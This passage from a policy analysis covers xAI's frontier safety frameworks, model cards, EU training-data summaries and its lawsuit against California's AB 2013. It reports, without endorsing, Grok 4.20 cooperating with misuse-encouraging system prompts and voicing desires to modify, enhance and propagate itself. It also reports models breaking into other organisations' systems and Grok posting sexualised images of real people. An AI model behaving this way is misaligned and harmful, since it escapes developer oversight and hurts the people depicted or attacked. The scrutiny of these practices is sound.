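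The rate for Grok 4.20 was much lower. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI suggested that this was because the model had become better at following instructions. It blamed the same improvement for Grok 4.20 cooperating in 32% of test scenarios where the system prompt encouraged misuse, compared with 16% for Grok 4. This supports the critics' view that MASK measures obedience as much as honesty. xAI also asked the model what it would do if it had no duties or constraints, and it expressed desires to modify itself, increase its intelligence and propagate itself. These answers seem more relevant to loss of control than lying on MASK, but xAI had no threshold for them.

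By July 2026 xAI was trading as SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), six days before the date on the model's card. The gap for Grok 4 was six weeks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses a version of MASK that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change addresses the objection about the zoo employee, but it means the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. SpaceXAI, which had removed the pass mark from its framework two weeks earlier, described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

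### Two rewrites

The first rewrite changed little. On 30 December 2025 xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier AI Framework and stated that it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Much of the text is copied from the August version, including a footnote and page number that now interrupt a sentence about biology protocols. The new version kept both numbers and the escape clause.

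The main addition was California's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI's own texts had referred to more than a hundred deaths, whereas the Act's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. xAI also said it would review risks such as evasion of oversight before using a model extensively inside the company.

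xAI rewrote its framework in the version of 30 June 2026. It organised the new version around the four risks that signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must always consider, and credited the Code for the terminology (xAI, 2026).

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use; loss of control | The same, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
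| Restricted queries answered | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No number |
| MASK dishonesty rate | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No number |
| Benchmarks named | Yes | Yes | None |
| Benefits may outweigh a benchmark result | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Outside experts named | SecureBio, NIST, RAND, EBRC | The same | None |
| Section on public transparency and third-party review | Yes | Yes | Removed |

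Some of the changes are improvements. xAI now says that it will develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. It has also removed the escape clause, which brings the framework closer to the Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models than anything xAI had published before. The company also commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. Its security plans now cover state-sponsored attackers, whereas in earlier versions it claimed protection only against a "motivated non-state actor". The framework now covers harmful manipulation too, but this mostly reflects existing practice, because xAI had already tested Grok 4.20 for it in April.

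But xAI no longer tells the public what level of risk it considers acceptable. The June text mentions risk tiers and thresholds without stating any, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Outsiders could tell from the August framework that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed, but the June text doesn't give them enough information to reach that conclusion about any model.

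### What the June text leaves out

SpaceXAI's later statements about its thresholds don't match the published framework. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) cites the June text, states that it "defines the capability thresholds", and reports that Grok 4.6 scored below them on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The public text defines no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 got 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the average for expert virologists, so it would be useful to know where the threshold lies. Either the statement is a mistake or SpaceXAI has a fuller, unpublished version of the framework.

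The published June text contains no measurable tiers, so on its own it would not satisfy the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It may be a public summary, though, which would be normal because the Code requires the complete framework only for the AI Office. The AI Office may have a fuller version, with measurable tiers, test results and reasons that completely satisfy the chapter.

The Seoul commitments are harder to reconcile with the June text because they call for public disclosure. The August and December versions partly met paragraph II, on thresholds, by stating numbers, which the June version omits. Paragraph VII's exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details can hardly apply to two numbers that xAI had already published for ten months. The model cards make up for some of the loss. In the Grok 4.6 card, for example, SpaceXAI reported that the model refused all dangerous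 biology and chemistry queries in its internal test sets, which would have met the old limit of 1 in 20. But the card does not state what score would have stopped the release.

xAI has also become less forthcoming about the role of outsiders, which paragraph VIII covers. In August 2025 it named four organisations that had helped it identify the critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. In June 2026 it listed expert panels and community consultations among the methods it may use, but named nobody. It did not name the outside evaluators to whom it gave access to Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, although it credited Scale AI with testing whether Grok 4.6 refuses radiological and nuclear queries. Since paragraph VIII does not oblige companies to consult anyone, a vague answer is a less serious breach than a missing threshold.

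xAI has not explained why it removed the numbers. One possible reason is legal. As Gallagher notes, California now requires frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, it broke only its own rule. A similar release in early 2026 could have broken the law, and a company can avoid that risk by publishing a framework with no numbers in it. This is speculation about xAI's motives, but the incentive applies to every company covered by the law.

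The June version was still current when SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.6 model card in August. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* page also lists a later model, Grok 4.7, but its model card, if one exists, is hard to find.

### Outside grades and the image scandal

Outside assessors have mostly rated xAI poorly. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D, and no company got more than a C+. A panel of independent experts set the grades using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The index covers companies' overall safety practices, and this edition came out before both rewrites of xAI's framework. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) instead reviewed Grok as a product for families. The organisation, which rates media and technology for children, tested the mobile app, the website and the Grok account on X. In January 2026 it rated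 the overall risk "Unacceptable", citing safety failures, poor age verification and failing content moderation. This rating reveals little about weapons or loss of control, but it is based on how Grok behaved in use, which xAI's frameworks barely address.

The review appeared during a scandal over sexualised images. Around the turn of the year, users of X got Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress or sexualise them, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Seoul commitments probably do not cover this, because they concern severe risks and xAI had set its own limits around mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. The Safety and Security chapter is more likely to apply. The images fit none of its four mandatory risks, including harmful manipulation, but signatories must also report serious incidents. These include serious harm to fundamental rights, and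 sexualised images of real people could well qualify. Whether they do would depend partly on whether the harm came from Grok itself or from Grok Imagine, the separate image generator it can call on. Any such report would have gone to the AI Office, so the public would not know whether xAI filed one.

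## How xAI has met the EU's transparency and copyright duties (August 2025 to December 2026)

Because xAI did not sign the Transparency and Copyright chapters, it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with Article 53 of the AI Act. Most of this is not public, because the Act requires xAI to publish a summary of its training content but not its technical documentation, the information it gives business customers or its copyright policy. xAI's summaries also include answers to questions about copyright, so they provide evidence on two of its four duties.

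### Almost a year without a summary

Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary from the day of release, and older models need one by 2 August 2027. The AI Office published the template only nine days before the duty began, and could not enforce it for the first year.

In January 2026, two researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and a colleague at Mozilla searched for published summaries of training content. They looked first at xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI and found none, but they found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). On 4 March, they wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI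 had failed to meet a legal obligation that small teams had managed to fulfil.

They did not name any Grok models, but the release dates narrow down which ones they could mean. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so its summary is not due yet. Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 followed between August and November 2025. xAI could argue that Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 are versions of Grok 4 and share its later deadline, since a model derived from another may not need its own summary unless the differences are significant. That argument is harder to make for Grok Code Fast 1, which is a separate coding model.

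The AI Accountability Lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries by December 2026. Only two entries are for Grok, and neither covers a model from 2025. No Grok model is on the lab's list of 46 missing summaries either. But that list is preliminary and includes Anthropic models from the same months, so Grok's absence looks more like a gap in the list than a finding that xAI had no summaries to publish.

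### What xAI's summaries disclose

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July and gives 14 July as the model's EU release date, so xAI appears to have met the deadline for this model. It was also earlier than some rivals. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began, although the model was already months old.

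xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) followed on 29 July and covers Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, a speech model. On 12 August the company updated the first summary to cover Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the provider's name as SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC".

| | Grok 4.5 (8 July) | Grok Voice (29 July) | Grok 4.6 update (12 August) |
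|---|---|---|---|
| Text, in tokens (word fragments) | Over 10 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Over 1 billion | None | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Over 1 million hours | Under 10,000 hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Public datasets named | None | Four | None |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Kinds of site, and X by name |
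| Opt-outs respected | X users; otherwise unspecified "signals" | X users; instructions on web content | X users; instructions on web content |
| Piracy sites | Not mentioned | US list used "as a signal" | US list used "as a signal" |

The sizes reveal little because most fall in the template's open-ended top band. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for choosing broad ranges over the precise figures the group had proposed.

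xAI is responsible for the vagueness about sources. The template asks for a list of large public datasets, and for Grok 4.5 xAI answered only that its data came mainly from "publicly available sources from the Internet". It answered the same question properly for Grok Voice, naming Common Voice, LibriSpeech, VoxPopuli and FLEURS, which include volunteers' recordings, audiobooks and European Parliament debates. For Grok 4.5, xAI also reports licensing text and images from rightsholders, obtaining private datasets from unnamed third parties and generating synthetic data with its own models.

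xAI crawled the web from January 2024 to June 2026. It names its crawler, which Mistral, for one, had not done by August, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). But where the template asks for the most relevant domain names, xAI lists categories such as patent databases and document-sharing platforms. A newspaper or a photographer can't learn from this whether xAI used their work. The lab found that no other provider had listed the websites it crawled either.

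The summaries also don't make clear how much xAI used people's conversations with Grok. xAI writes that it "may use" them, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. The August update adds that training for Grok 4.6 included anonymised workflow data from Cursor, an AI coding tool.

xAI's copyright disclosures became more specific within weeks. The first summary's only example of honouring a rights reservation was that xAI does not train on posts by X users who have opted out, which does not help publishers whose work is elsewhere on the web. The two later summaries add that xAI respects instructions not to train on crawled content. They still do not name robots.txt or any other protocol that xAI honours, although the template calls for this, and they do not explain how its data suppliers handle opt-outs.

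According to the later summaries, xAI also uses the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets" as a signal when deciding whether to exclude sites that persistently infringe copyright. This is similar to the piracy measure in the Copyright chapter, which xAI had refused to sign, but it is weaker because xAI relies on an American list and does not promise to exclude every site on it.

xAI uses filters, keyword rules and classifiers to keep illegal content out of its training data. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab pointed out that xAI's Grok summary did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The update five days later left that passage unchanged. The gap is conspicuous after January's scandal over sexualised images, though the scandal concerned Grok's output, not its training data.

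### xAI beside companies that signed the whole Code

The Dublin group grades each summary on up to 242 questions, leaving out those that do not apply. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights it by importance, and a second person checks the result. The group then averages the scores across eight parts of the document. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework*, a C+ starts at 60%, a C at 50% and a D+ at 40%.

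| Company | Chapters signed | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | One | Grok Voice Think Fast | C+ | C |
| xAI | One | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Google | All | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | All | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| Mistral | All | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI | All | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | All | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
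| Meta | None | Muse Spark | C | D+ |

xAI's summaries are about as good as those of its large rivals, and slightly more useful than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Refusing the Transparency chapter has not made them visibly worse, which makes sense because the Code does not cover the summary. Maynard, whose website compares these documents, makes the same point about keeping the two apart, and found that xAI was the first provider in his comparison to publish a summary without signing the Code. (xAI did tick "No" when the template asked whether it was a signatory, but the question concerns only the commitments on copyright.)

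Small differences between grades mean little because the group chose the weights itself. It also assumes that an answer is true unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a good grade shows that a company filled in the form well, not that it trained its model lawfully. The group thinks that low-quality summaries probably breach Article 53, so a company whose summary is as good as its competitors' may still not comply. The Swiss AI Initiative's summaries for its Apertus models were much better, earning an A and an A+, though a developer that relies on open data has fewer commercial reasons to be vague.

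### The AI Office begins to ask

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to impose fines, evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

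Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not ask every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

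Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It wrote to developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not replying.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. In October Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of questions about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether xAI received either kind of request. xAI had published summaries for its newest models by 24 August, so the first reason for a copyright request is less likely to apply, but its 2025 models or an unanswered informal question could still have prompted one.

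### xAI's case against disclosing training data

xAI explained its July 2025 objections to the Code in two sentences. It has argued at much greater length against a similar law in California, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). Since 1 January 2026 the law has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It lists 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued the state's attorney general on 29 December 2025, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* recounts.

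In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to suspend enforcement against it, on three grounds:

- **Property.** xAI regards the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, as trade secrets. Forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It gives the example of legal data. Every developer knows about court websites, but one that also uses less obvious sources has an advantage, which it would lose once rivals learned of them.
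- **Free speech.** xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and does little for the consumers it is supposed to help. They care how well a model performs, not what data went into it. As an example of useful information, xAI cited its Grok 4 Fast model card.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a high-level summary must be, so developers may disclose too much to be safe.

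California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which a state may require more freely than other speech. They help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The state also argues that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

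xAI's own conduct supports the state on this last point. In a footnote, it told the court that it had already posted a "high-level, limited disclosure" that revealed no trade secrets, as part of its December 2025 framework. It sued because California might demand more. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries too, and that if the state accepts such general ones, xAI will struggle to show that the law takes anything of value. xAI is on firmer ground with models released before the law existed, because it had more reason then to expect that its data would stay secret.

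Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company would probably win, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail on free speech, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

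xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on free speech could also endanger other American disclosure laws, including the California act that requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

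### How far the argument applies in Europe

The American Constitution does not limit EU law, so even a complete victory for xAI's constitutional claims in California would leave its duties under Article 53 unchanged. The complaint about vagueness is also weaker in the EU, where the AI Office's template sets out what to report field by field.

Trade secrets are a concern in both places, but EU law already makes some allowance for them. Blankvoort and colleagues explain that the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not technically detailed, and that the AI Office weighed business confidentiality when it wrote the template. Companies can therefore report dataset size in broad bands. xAI has now done so for three models, six months after telling a court that the size of its datasets was a trade secret.

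The main conflict is over the names of sources. xAI told the California court that its rivals would immediately try to acquire any source they were missing. Rightsholders need the same names to find out whether xAI used their work, and the EU requires the summary partly to help them enforce their rights. xAI's argument that consumers have little use for the information therefore does not help it much in Europe.

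xAI could still argue that its choice and mix of public sources is valuable. But the template requires it to name only large public datasets and the most relevant domains, many of which rivals can probably guess. That would reveal much less about xAI's methods than a complete list would.
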